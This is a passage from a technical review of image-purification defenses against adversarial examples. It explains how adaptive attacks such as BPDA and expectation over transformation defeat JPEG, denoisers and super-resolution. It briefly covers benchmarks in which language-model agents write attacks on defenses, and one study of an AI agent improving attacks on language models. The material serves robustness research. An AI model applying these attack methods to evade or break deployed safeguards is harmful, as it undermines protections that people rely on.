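In the first row, where the attacks ignored the compression, JPEG at quality 25 stopped nearly all of them. Computing the gradient through the same compression raised the success rate from 0.1% to 64.5%, but the resulting images hardly worked at other quality levels. For the last row, Shin and Song combined the gradients from all four versions of the system, with more weight on those that the attack was fooling least, and produced a single perturbation that worked at every setting.

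This weakens the case for choosing the JPEG quality at random, as SHIELD does, because the attacker doesn't need to guess the setting. It isn't a direct test of SHIELD, which also varies the quality within each picture and uses retrained networks. Strong compression still helped somewhat, since the combined attack succeeded less often at quality 25 than without JPEG, but it also reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 70.7% to 60.2%.

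### Three ways to lose a gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner developed more general tools in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that were claimed, or could plausibly be claimed, to withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the researchers' term for gradient masking caused by a defense's design. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. The attacker knew the classifier and the defense, but not the random numbers the defense would draw.

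They distinguished three kinds of obfuscated gradient:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. Rounding and choosing from a list both cause them, and so can numerical errors.
- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defense is random. A gradient computed for one draw may be a poor guide to the next.
- Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defense runs a network many times and feeds each output back in. The chain rule multiplies the gradient by a factor for every pass. Fifty factors of 0.8 shrink it to about 0.00001 of its size, and fifty factors of 1.2 enlarge it about 9,000 times.

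### BPDA

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with shattered gradients. If z = g(x) is the purified image, the chain rule gives the gradient of the whole system as

∇ₓL(f(g(x)), y) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(f(z), y)

J(x) lists how fast each value in the purifier's output changes with each value in its input. The attacker can compute the second factor, which involves only the classifier. J(x) is the missing part, and BPDA substitutes the corresponding rates from a smooth function that resembles g. One step of the attack goes as follows:

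1. Run the current image xₜ through the real purifier to get z.
2. Run the classifier on z and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to z.
3. Carry this gradient back to xₜ through the smooth stand-in.
4. Move xₜ in the resulting direction and project it back into the budget, as in ordinary PGD.

The simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The gradient then carries over from z to xₜ as it is, and the update becomes

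xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇_z L(f(z), y))), with z = g(xₜ)

This differs from an attack on the bare classifier only in measuring the gradient at the purified image instead of at xₜ, so the attack keeps responding to whatever the purifier leaves behind. Using the identity in both the forward and backward passes would reproduce the non-adaptive attack. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing a component with its approximation in both passes was useless against one defense and many times less effective against another.

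BPDA's gradients are only approximate, so it often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients. The researchers ran each attack until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps.

The identity trick, known as the straight-through estimator, comes from work on training networks that contain rounding. Attacks on JPEG still use it. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) applies it to the rounding step to make perturbations that survive compression and interfere with deepfake generators trained on a person's photographs. The optimizer learns which wave patterns JPEG preserves and moves the perturbation into the coarse and medium ones.

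### Why the identity works as a stand-in

A purifier g is supposed to leave the picture recognizable, so designers aim for g(x) ≈ x. If they succeed, the identity function is a fair approximation of g, and an attacker can get a usable gradient by replacing the derivative of g with that of the identity, which is trivial to compute.

Suppose that a purifier g never moves any image by more than a distance η. Then g(x + δ) − g(x) differs from δ by at most 2η, so g cannot completely erase a perturbation longer than 2η. To erase every perturbation of size ε, it must move some images by at least ε/2.

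Real purifiers often make larger changes than this, so the bound alone doesn't explain why the identity works against them. For example, three-bit rounding can move a pixel value by up to 18 brightness levels. But it preserves small changes on average, so its average slope is 1 even though its slope is zero almost everywhere. The identity's slope matches that average, so its errors at individual pixels can largely cancel over many pixels and many steps of the attack.

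### A four-pixel example

A small linear model shows both what a filter achieves and how a poor test exaggerates it. Take an image of four pixels and a classifier whose score is

4x₁ − 2x₂ + 2x₃ − 4x₄

so its weights are (4, −2, 2, −4). The purifier replaces the first two pixels with their average, and the last two with theirs.

An attacker who ignores the filter moves each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which gives the perturbation ε(+, −, +, −). Without the filter, the score rises by 4ε + 2ε + 2ε + 4ε = 12ε. With the filter, each pair contains one +ε and one −ε, which average to zero, so the score doesn't change.

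An attacker who accounts for the filter calculates how each original pixel affects the final score. The first two pixels each have an effective weight of (4 − 2)/2 = 1, and the last two each have (2 − 4)/2 = −1. The best perturbation is therefore ε(+, +, −, −). Averaging two equal values leaves them unchanged, so the filter does not alter this perturbation, and the score rises by 4ε − 2ε − 2ε + 4ε = 4ε.

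The filter reduces the shift an attacker can cause from 12ε to 4ε. However, the non-adaptive test measures a shift of zero, which wrongly suggests complete protection at any budget.

Even the threefold reduction doesn't guarantee that a given image becomes harder to attack. Suppose a positive score means the correct class. The image (0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2) scores 1.2 with or without the filter, so the ε needed to bring its score to zero rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The image (0.6, 0.2, 0.5, 0.1) scores 2.6 without the filter but only 0.2 with it, because averaging removes the fine detail its score depended on. The ε needed for this image falls from about 0.22 to 0.05.

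The same example shows how BPDA with the identity can fail when the identity is a poor approximation of the filter. The classifier's gradient is (4, −2, 2, −4) at every image, including purified ones. The identity passes this gradient back unchanged, so the attack again adds ε(+, −, +, −), which the filter erases. Extra steps don't help because the gradient never changes.

Any purifier that heavily alters even clean images carries this risk. The four-pixel filter has an exact gradient, which an attacker can use directly. If a purifier has no useful gradient, an attacker can collect pairs of its inputs and outputs and train a network to imitate it, as Räber and colleagues did with one of their compression networks.

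The identity function is also unsuitable when a defense's output isn't an image. Thermometer encoding, another of the ICLR defenses, turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a smooth ramp on the backward pass. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255, accuracy was 50% under the designers' own attack and 0% under BPDA.

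### Expectation over transformation

Randomness requires a different tool. The attacker can't predict which random numbers the purifier will draw, but can look for a perturbation that works on average. If t is a random version of the purifier, expectation over transformation (EOT) uses the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[L(f(t(x)), y)] ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇ₓL(f(tᵢ(x)), y)

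At each step, the attacker runs the purifier k times with fresh random numbers, computes a gradient for each run and moves the image in the direction of their average. The parts of the gradients that depend on a particular draw tend to cancel, while the shared part remains. With independent draws, averaging 25 gradients cuts the random error to a fifth. If the purifier also contains rounding or a search, the attacker uses BPDA in each of the k runs.

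A defense by Xie and colleagues shows why attacks on randomized defenses need fresh random draws. It enlarges each image to a random size and pads it to 331 by 331 pixels at a random position, which allows about 12,500 combinations. Xie and colleagues tested an attack on a small, fixed set of these combinations, which reduced accuracy to 32.8% on images that the network had originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack over many more combinations as "computationally impossible", but EOT only has to sample them. It reduced accuracy to 0% at a perturbation budget of about 8/255, even when an attack counted as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten runs. Athalye and colleagues concluded that the earlier attack had overfitted to its fixed set.

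### The collapse of the five transformations

With these two tools, the researchers got past all five of the transformations that Guo and colleagues had tested.

| Transformation | Obstacle to the gradient | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | Random choice of crops | EOT |
| Bit-depth reduction | Rounding | BPDA with the identity |
| JPEG compression | Rounding | BPDA with the identity |
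| Total variation minimization | Random pixel dropout and an optimization for every image | EOT and BPDA |
| Image quilting | Search for similar patches and random choice among them | EOT and BPDA |

The test used an Inception-v3 classifier and the smallest perturbation size that Guo and colleagues had considered, 0.01 of the image's Euclidean length. At this size, their strongest transformations had kept accuracy above 60%. The new attack reduced accuracy with the strongest of these to 0%, and the network assigned the attacker's randomly selected target class every time.

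The perturbations were faint. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* gives their root-mean-square size as 0.05 in the text but 0.005 in the summary table. Only the smaller figure fits, because a typical photograph has a root-mean-square pixel value of around 0.5, and 1% of that is 0.005, or about 1.3 brightness levels out of 255. Guo and colleagues had tested perturbations up to eight times as large.

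Total variation minimization and quilting failed even though they are random and have no usable gradient. Quilting may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how it works, as Guo and colleagues suggested privately to Athalye and colleagues, who mention this in a footnote. Combining several transformations is unlikely to help much, since earlier work had found that a combination of defenses is usually little stronger than the best one alone.

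### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

Two of the other ICLR defenses were purifiers built on generative models, which learn what ordinary images look like. PixelDefend searches within a fixed distance of the input for an image to which its model assigns a higher probability. The search runs the model repeatedly, and PixelDefend's designers thought an attack on the whole system was impractical because of vanishing gradients and the computation required. BPDA avoids both problems by replacing the backward pass through the search with the identity function. This approximation is reasonable because the search keeps its output close to the input. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of about 8/255, the attack reduced accuracy to 9%, compared with the 46% the designers had reported.

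Defense-GAN replaces the input with the closest image that its generator can produce. The generator turns a short list of numbers, z, into an image, and Defense-GAN searches for the z whose image best matches the input. Athalye and colleagues attacked it with reparameterization, their technique for handling vanishing and exploding gradients, which searches over z directly. On MNIST, they found digits that the generator could produce exactly and that looked like the originals, but that the classifier got wrong. A version of Defense-GAN that always found the closest image would return these digits unchanged, so its accuracy against this attack would be 0%.

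The real Defense-GAN did better because its search for z doesn't always find the closest image, and the resulting errors disturbed the adversarial digits enough to spoil the attack. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded only 45% of the time, which left 55% accuracy. Of the seven defenses, this was the only one the researchers didn't fully circumvent. The adversarial digits are still a problem for the theory behind it, because moving an image back to the set of natural-looking images can't help if that set also contains adversarial images.

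The two ICLR defenses that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. The version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of about 8/255. Placing PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier did not increase robustness.

### Signs of gradient masking

Gradient masking often produces results that would make no sense if the attack were working properly. Athalye and colleagues list five.

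| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | The iterative attack should be stronger, so it has probably become stuck |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | Extra knowledge should not make an attacker weaker |
| An attack without a budget fails on some images | The attacker could replace the whole picture |
| Random sampling finds adversarial images that gradients miss | Useful gradients should find them much more easily |
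| A larger budget does not raise the success rate | The larger budget includes every perturbation in the smaller one |

The compression network tested by Räber and colleagues showed the second sign, because white-box PGD was the weakest attack on it. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training showed it too. Its designers reported 80% accuracy under their white-box attack, but adversarial images made for a different network reduced accuracy to 67%. BPDA then reduced it to 30%, well below the accuracy of adversarial training alone.

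Another defense, an ensemble based on error-correcting codes, reportedly kept nearly 40% accuracy when every pixel value could change by 0.5. An attacker allowed changes that large can turn every image the same uniform gray, so no classifier can then recognize more than one class. Tramèr and colleagues cite the figure as a clear sign of masking. Their own attack reduced accuracy to 5% with changes limited to 0.031, where the designers had reported 57%.

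Papers began to use the list as a test for defenses to pass, although Athalye and colleagues had warned that it might not cover every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found a counterexample in parametric noise injection, which adds noise of a learned strength inside a network and shows none of the five signs. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with and without the noise. Under ten steps of PGD at 4/255, one version of the noise raised accuracy from 50.94% to 60.60%. When the attack averaged 25 gradients at each step, accuracy with the noise fell to 44.50%, below that of the network without noise.

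### Checks that expose it

Running the same attack for longer is the easiest check. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues reexamined a defense that trains several networks to give diverse predictions. Its designers had tested it with a ten-step attack, each step a tenth of the budget. At a budget of 0.01 on CIFAR-10, tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Using 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times per image reduced it to 7%. A different attack on the images still classified correctly reduced it to 0%.

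Another simple test is to raise the perturbation budget until accuracy reaches zero. If accuracy levels off above zero, something other than the size of the budget is making the attack fail. Attacks transferred from another network are useful because they don't need the defense's gradients.

Gradient-free attacks run the system on many slightly different images and infer from its outputs which way to change the image. Tramèr and colleagues used a related method against a network that keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes its output jump erratically. They estimated a smoothed gradient from 20,000 small random changes to the input at each step, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. Such estimates can require a lot of computation. Against a purifier, a learned stand-in may need less, since the attacker can reuse it for every image.

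When a defense is tested with several attacks, accuracy should be reported under the best attack for each image, as Athalye and colleagues recommend. If one attack fools the classifier on half of the images and another fools it on the other half, accuracy is 50% under each attack alone but 0% against an attacker who can try both.

A single successful attack is enough to show that a defense is not robust, but none of these checks can prove that it is, because a proof would have to rule out every possible attack.

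### Fitting the attack to the defense

Tramèr and colleagues defeated the thirteen defenses in their study using only well-known tools. Many designers had tested their defense with an attack that had worked on an earlier one, without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues stated the general problem as an informal theorem that, for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it but is still not robust.

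ME-Net, one of the thirteen, resembles the total variation purifier. It randomly discards pixels and reconstructs the image by matrix estimation, which fills in missing values by assuming that the picture has a simple overall structure. The original evaluation used BPDA for the reconstruction but did not use EOT to average over the random choice of pixels. Adding EOT reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 15% at 8/255. Removing the purifier didn't make the attack stronger, which suggests that the remaining robustness came from the classifier, which was trained on reconstructed images, rather than from the cleaning.

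ME-Net with adversarial training was less robust than adversarial training alone, probably because the adversarial images used for training came from the same incomplete attack, so the network learned to resist only weak attacks.

A purifier similar to JPEG was even easier to defeat. It keeps only an image's largest frequency coefficients and is meant to stop attacks that change a few pixels by any amount. Tramèr and colleagues made the purifier differentiable and ran a standard attack through it. The attack had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network.

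They advised keeping attacks simple. An attack should include the whole defense where possible, especially any preprocessing, and should add complications only when plain gradient descent fails. They regarded BPDA as a last resort, because a poor stand-in can itself make the attack fail. They also held that adaptive attacks must be designed by hand, and that no automated tool could evaluate defenses comprehensively. As an example, they cited AutoAttack, a fixed set of standard attacks, which only partially defeated two defenses that they had broken completely.

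### Attacks written by language models

Language models offer a different kind of automation, because they can read each defense's code and write a new attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well such systems do this. It contains 51 implementations of published defenses, taken from researchers' own code, and 24 simpler versions written as teaching exercises. For each defense, the system receives the code and 1,000 images to perturb. An attack succeeds if it cuts accuracy to less than half its original level.

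General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses, so the researchers built an agent that works in four stages. Using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it got 31 of the 51 published defenses to run, made 22 differentiable, completed a single FGSM step against 13 and extended this to an iterative attack against 11.

Many of the failures involved the same obstacles that purifiers present to human attackers. The most common problem at the first stage was complicated preprocessing code, and the problem at the second stage was almost always a component with no obvious differentiable version. In one case, the model wrote its own backward pass that returned the sum of the input pixels, which gave a nonzero gradient that was useless for an attack. When an iterative attack failed because of obfuscated gradients, the model never found the right fix. Old software was another obstacle, and no model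 broke any of the 16 defenses written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library.

Newer models improved the results within months. The July 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defenses and 79% of the teaching exercises. Combining the successes of several agents raised these figures to 37% and 87%. The figures aren't conclusive about individual defenses, because some implementations were simplified or had poorly chosen settings. They also come from models more than a year old and probably understate what current ones can do. *Claudini* (2026), which studies attacks on language models rather than image classifiers, reports that an AI research agent substantially improved on existing attack algorithms, and describes this as a step toward fully automated adaptive testing.

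## Trained denoisers and super-resolution, 2018 onward

JPEG and total variation minimization follow fixed rules, whereas a neural network can learn from examples how to restore a picture, which usually preserves more detail. Two such purifiers drew attention in 2018 and 2019. One was a denoiser trained on adversarial images, and the other used a super-resolution network, which enlarges pictures and was trained only on clean ones. Neither network hinders an attacker much, because gradients pass through it as easily as through the classifier.

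### Small errors that grow

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, began with the obvious training goal. They gave a network adversarial images and trained it to minimize the pixel error

L = ‖x̂ − x‖₁

where x is the clean image, x̂ is the network's output, and the double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute differences.

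Liao and colleagues compared two designs. An autoencoder squeezes the picture through a narrow middle layer and rebuilds it, which loses fine detail. With an autoencoder in front, an Inception-v3 classifier's accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures fell from 76.7% to 58.3%. A U-Net also shrinks the picture in stages and enlarges it again, but at each size a direct link carries detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. Their U-Net estimates only the perturbation, which is then subtracted from the input, so an estimate of zero leaves the picture unchanged. With the U-Net, accuracy on unaltered pictures was 75.3%.

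At a budget of 16/255, the U-Net removed most of the perturbation, reducing the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164. But accuracy on these images was 13.8% with the U-Net and 14.4% without it. The autoencoder left more than twice as much pixel error as the U-Net, but accuracy with it was 36.7%.

To explain this, the researchers measured how far the classifier's internal activations strayed from those for the clean image. If f_l(x) is the list of activations at layer l, the relative deviation is

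E_l = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁ / ‖f_l(x)‖₁

Liao and colleagues averaged the deviation over 30 adversarial images. In the early layers, it was much smaller for denoised images than for adversarial images that had not been denoised, but it grew from layer to layer and was nearly as large at the top. They call this growth the error amplification effect. Random noise produced a much smaller deviation at the top.

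The linear model from earlier shows why a small residue can matter. In that model, a perturbation of 4/255 raised the score by about 24. A denoiser that removes three quarters of the change at every pixel but leaves the signs the same still leaves a rise of about 6, which is about a hundred times the typical effect of random changes at the full budget.

### The guided denoiser

Liao and colleagues kept the U-Net and changed its loss to

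L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁

They took l to be either the last convolutional layer or the logits, the class scores before conversion to probabilities. The classifier's weights stayed fixed during training, and the gradient passed back through the classifier to the denoiser. Another variant used the ordinary classification loss, which requires labeled images. They called the whole family the high-level representation guided denoiser.

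The new logit loss penalizes a residue r according to its effect on the classifier. In the linear model, the pixel loss adds up the size of r at every pixel, while the logit loss counts only |w·r|, which can be zero even when r is large.

The training data came from 30,000 ImageNet pictures, each attacked in seven ways using FGSM and short runs of I-FGSM against three classifiers, singly or together. Perturbation budgets ranged from 1/255 to 16/255. Training took at most 30 passes through the resulting 210,000 images, compared with about 200 passes through 1.2 million images for ensemble adversarial training.

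The table gives accuracy in percent. The attacks in the middle columns targeted the defended Inception-v3 or a group of classifiers that included it. Those in the last two columns targeted Inception-v4, which was not used in the training.

| Defense | No attack | Inception-v3, 4/255 | Inception-v3, 16/255 | Inception-v4, 4/255 | Inception-v4, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 14.5 | 14.4 | 61.2 | 41.0 |
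| Denoiser, pixel loss | 75.3 | 20.0 | 13.8 | 67.5 | 55.7 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9 | 69.8 | 58.0 | 72.4 | 62.0 |
| Denoiser, feature loss | 76.1 | 73.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 71.8 |
| Denoiser, logit loss | 76.2 | 75.2 | 69.2 | 75.1 | 72.2 |
| Denoiser, label loss | 74.9 | 75.8 | 73.2 | 74.5 | 71.1 |

The denoiser also transferred to new classes and to a different classifier. One trained on 750 of the ImageNet classes gave 65.7% accuracy on the other 250 at a perturbation size of 16/255. Another, guided by Inception-v3, gave 71.7% when placed in front of a ResNet, close to the 72.9% from a denoiser guided by that ResNet.

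The organizers of the NIPS 2017 competition ran each defense against 91 untargeted and 65 targeted attacks, on 5,000 images the teams had not seen. Liao and colleagues put a separately trained denoiser in front of each of four classifiers and averaged the class scores. They came first among 107 teams, with a normalized score of 0.9532. The runner-up scored 0.9235, and its system took more than twice as long to run. Two of Liao and colleagues' four classifiers had undergone ensemble adversarial training, so the score doesn't measure the effect of the denoisers alone.

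The guided denoiser's outputs were further from the original images, pixel by pixel, than the adversarial images had been. Liao and colleagues compared the change the denoiser subtracted with the true perturbation and found a strong correlation, but also a lot of scatter and a tendency to overshoot. They concluded that the denoiser partly removes the attacker's perturbation and partly adds a helpful one of its own. This departs from the premise that reconstructing an image faithfully removes the attack. The denoiser relies on the same sensitivity in the classifier that the attacker exploits, and an attacker who knows about the denoiser can try to manipulate both the denoiser and the classifier.

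### Attacks through the denoiser

All the figures above come from attacks that did not account for the denoiser. Liao and colleagues call the attacks on Inception-v3 "white-box", but acknowledge in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the established term. Guo and colleagues would call them gray-box.

Two groups soon tested attacks on the denoiser and classifier together. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) first repeated the oblivious attack on ImageNet at a budget of 2/255 and measured 75% accuracy. When they then ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier as a single network, accuracy fell to 0%.

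In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) tested the two defenses presented at that year's CVPR computer vision conference as secure against white-box attacks. For the denoiser, they used the code and trained weights released by Liao and colleagues. Unmodified PGD through the denoiser, with a budget of 4/255, reduced accuracy to 0% and produced the attacker's chosen label every time. The other defense, pixel deflection, replaces random pixels with neighboring ones. Attacking it required BPDA, which also reduced accuracy to 0%.

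The guided denoiser had no gradient masking to overcome. It had looked robust only because its designers hadn't run an attack through it.

Liao and colleagues justified their choice of test by arguing that practical systems are less likely to face white-box attacks, which makes protection against black-box attacks more valuable. Uesato and colleagues accept that the guided denoiser was real progress against attackers who have no access to the model and don't know which defense is in use. Athalye and Carlini reply that a serious attacker would consider that a defense might be present, and that even a black-box attacker may know its general design. In their experience, defenses that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box attacks too.

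Despite these results, *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still repeats the original claim that the guided denoiser makes a classifier more robust to white-box attacks.

A trained denoiser can make a classifier less robust. Uesato and colleagues recall a 2014 experiment on MNIST by Gu and Rigazio, in which an autoencoder helped against oblivious attacks but made the combined system more vulnerable to white-box attacks than the classifier alone. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, measured the same effect on adversarially trained classifiers, which already had some robustness. On CIFAR-10, 40 steps of PGD at 8/255 left one such classifier with 43.29% accuracy. With the guided denoiser in front, the same attack on the whole system left 7.86%. Two other trained purifiers,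 APE-G and NRP, reduced accuracy to 27.35% and 13.71% respectively. Clean accuracy hardly changed, so testing on clean images would not have revealed the loss of robustness.

Zhou and colleagues found that the denoiser amplified the attack, increasing the average distance between adversarial images and the originals from 7.51 to 18.68. They attribute this to the training data, which was made by attacking only the classifier and so contained no perturbations aimed at the denoiser.

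Their remedy was to generate new adversarial images against the full system throughout training and update only the denoiser. This raised accuracy under PGD to 41.65%, still slightly below the figure with no purifier. In a variant, they trained the classifier and denoiser together, then moved the denoiser to the original classifier. Accuracy rose to 43.89%, 0.6 percentage points above the bare classifier. Even these results may overstate the denoisers' robustness. On a different adversarially trained classifier, the guided denoiser scored 17.36% under AutoAttack but only 13.84% under PGD, although AutoAttack should be the harder test.

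### Super-resolution

*Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2019) describes a purifier that needs no training on adversarial images. It suppresses faint detail, then doubles the image's width and height with an existing super-resolution network.

The suppression step uses a wavelet transform, which splits a picture into a coarse version and several bands of detail at different scales and orientations. Most detail coefficients in a photograph are close to zero, with a few large ones at edges. Soft thresholding moves every coefficient w toward zero by a threshold t:

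D(w, t) = max(0, 1 − t/|w|) · w

With t = 4, a coefficient of 10 becomes 6 and a coefficient of 3 becomes 0. The method chooses a separate threshold for each band by a rule called BayesShrink,

t = σₙ² / σₓ, with σₓ² = σ² − σₙ²

where σ is the spread of the coefficients in the band and σₙ is the assumed spread of the noise, which Mustafa and colleagues set to 0.04. A busy band with a spread of 0.2 gets a threshold of about 0.008 and stays almost intact. A quiet band with a spread of 0.05 gets a threshold of about 0.053, which erases most of it. If the assumed noise accounts for all of the spread, the rule sets the whole band to zero.

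BayesShrink assumes that the noise is random and independent of the picture. Mustafa and colleagues acknowledge that an adversarial perturbation is neither. The wavelet transform is a weighted sum, and once the threshold is fixed, soft thresholding has a slope of 1 for every coefficient it doesn't set to zero. Much of the gradient therefore passes through the wavelet step, although Mustafa and colleagues describe it as non-differentiable and so hard to attack.

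The enlargement step uses EDSR, a super-resolution network trained on clean high-resolution photographs. Like Dziugaite and colleagues, Mustafa and colleagues assume that natural images lie on a thin surface, or manifold, and that adversarial images lie off it. Because EDSR has learned what detail real photographs contain, they expect the detail it adds to disrupt the attacker's pattern and return the image to the manifold.

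The test used 5,000 ImageNet pictures that the classifier labeled correctly when unaltered, so its accuracy before any attack or defense was 100%. All the attacks targeted the classifier without the defense. The table gives accuracy in percent for Inception-v3. Momentum I-FGSM carries part of each step's direction into the next, and the diverse-input versions randomly resize and pad the image while computing the attack.

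| Attack | No defense | JPEG | Quilting and total variation | Wavelets and super-resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 97.0 |
| FGSM, 2/255 | 31.7 | 62.3 | 70.2 | 94.2 |
| FGSM, 10/255 | 30.5 | 48.8 | 54.6 | 79.7 |
| I-FGSM, 16/255 | 11.4 | 77.5 | 85.7 | 96.2 |
| DeepFool | 0.4 | 81.2 | 85.9 | 96.1 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.8 | 80.5 | 85.3 | 96.0 |
| Momentum I-FGSM, 16/255 | 1.7 | 69.4 | 84.5 | 95.9 |
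| Diverse-input I-FGSM, 16/255 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 67.9 |
| Diverse-input with momentum, 16/255 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 31.7 |

Most of the defense's benefit came from super-resolution. Under I-FGSM, accuracy was 76.4% with wavelet denoising alone and 95.9% with super-resolution alone. The diverse-input attacks lowered accuracy far more, although they were also computed without accounting for the purifier. Their random resizing favors perturbations that survive a change of scale, and this purifier applies roughly that kind of change.

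Change of scale may also explain more of the protection than the manifold does. A perturbation matched to the classifier's filters at one size probably fits them poorly at another. Mustafa and colleagues tried nearest-neighbor enlargement, which repeats each pixel and adds no natural detail. On 1,000 pictures from the NIPS competition, it raised accuracy under I-FGSM from 10.1% to 86.4%, compared with 89.7% for EDSR without wavelets. It also did less harm than EDSR to unaltered pictures, with 94.9% accuracy against 90.4%. EDSR had a clearer advantage under FGSM at 10/255, with 69.8% against 52.9%. Bilinear enlargement gave 83.4% accuracy under I-FGSM, but only 41.9% when the researchers then shrank the pictures back to their original size.

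Their direct evidence for the manifold claim comes from a detector. They trained a network on 10,000 pairs of clean and adversarial pictures to tell the two apart, which it did with 99.6% accuracy. It then labeled about 91% of the super-resolved pictures as clean. This shows that enlargement removes the traces left by attacks on the bare classifier, but not that the pictures have become natural. The attack on Defense-GAN had already found adversarial digits within a generator's range.

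### How super-resolution fares against informed attackers

Mustafa and colleagues ran a white-box test in which the attacker knew both the denoising step and the super-resolution network. Accuracy on the competition pictures under I-FGSM at 16/255 was 30.7%, compared with 90.1% when the attacker ignored the defense. Under FGSM at 2/255, the figures were 60.7% and 87.5%. They nevertheless conclude that the defense works equally well against black-box and white-box attacks.

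The remaining 30.7% is poor evidence of robustness. Mustafa and colleagues' I-FGSM attack left the undefended classifier with 10.1% accuracy at a budget of 16/255, whereas Uesato and colleagues reduced an undefended ImageNet classifier to 0% with PGD at 2/255, which suggests that the I-FGSM attack was weak. Mustafa and colleagues also report that BPDA and EOT did not substantially break the defense, with EOT lowering accuracy by only 8.9% at 8/255. But EOT averages over random choices, and their purifier makes none. As a check for gradient masking, they point out that iterative attacks beat one-step attacks, but they cite results for undefended classifiers, and the comparison is informative only when the purifier and classifier are attacked together.

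Ding, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Delving into Deep Image Prior for Adversarial Defense*, included the super-resolution defense among their baselines. Under BPDA on CIFAR-10, it was up to about 50 percentage points less accurate than their own method. However, super-resolution had already reduced accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 92.9% to 45.2%, so the result is weak evidence about how the defense performs on large photographs. On ImageNet, they tested it only against oblivious attacks, and clean accuracy fell from 90.3% to 73.3%, a much larger loss than Mustafa and colleagues had reported. No independent adaptive test on ImageNet was found, and without one there is no good reason to consider the defense robust.

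Super-resolution networks can themselves be attacked, which is a further reason to doubt them as a defence. *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) found that small input changes can badly distort their output, because the errors spread through successive convolutions. An attack of 8/255 on EDSR reduced the output's signal-to-noise ratio to 16.14 decibels, equivalent to a typical error of about 40 brightness levels. Targeted attacks could change what the enlarged picture showed. An attacker who knows that EDSR is in use could exploit this sensitivity to fool the classifier that receives its output.

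*Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* (2026) uses super-resolution against a protective measure, removing perturbations that people add to portraits to hinder generative models. Models that scored better on standard restoration benchmarks did not necessarily remove the perturbations better. The person adding a perturbation must commit to it before anyone chooses a purification method, which gives an advantage to the person removing it.

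### Fitting a network to a single picture

A deep image prior needs no training data at all. It starts from a network g with random weights θ and a fixed random input z, and adjusts the weights until the output resembles the one picture x₀ that needs cleaning:

minimize over θ: ‖g_θ(z) − x₀‖²

Convolutional networks tend to reproduce broad shapes before fine detail. According to *Adversarial Example Defense via Perturbation Grading Strategy* (2022), early reconstructions contain mostly low frequencies, and later ones recover the high frequencies along with the perturbation. *Adversarial Perturbations Fool Deepfake Detectors* (2020) found in tests on deepfake detectors that perturbations became more apparent as the image grew sharper. The defense therefore depends on stopping the reconstruction at the right moment without knowing the correct label.

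DIPDefend, a 2020 method, chooses the moment from a smoothed curve of how closely the reconstruction matches the input. Ding and colleagues argue that this fails for attacks such as Carlini-Wagner, which leave the picture so close to the decision boundary that the curve shows no clear turn. They watch the classifier's labels instead. When the label changes between two successive reconstructions, they blend the two to find a picture b on the boundary, and then step away from the input:

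b + 0.5 · (b − x₀)

The final output is the average of up to 15 such pictures. On ImageNet, accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 67.8% with this method, 49.1% with DIPDefend and 49.3% with super-resolution. The attackers again knew nothing about the purifier, though Ding and colleagues call them white-box.

Stepping away from the input makes sense only if the input is adversarial. If a clean picture's reconstructions change from a wrong label to the right one, the same step pushes toward the wrong label. This may partly explain why accuracy on clean pictures fell from 90.3% to 84.5%. The method is also slow, since each ImageNet picture requires 3,000 weight updates.

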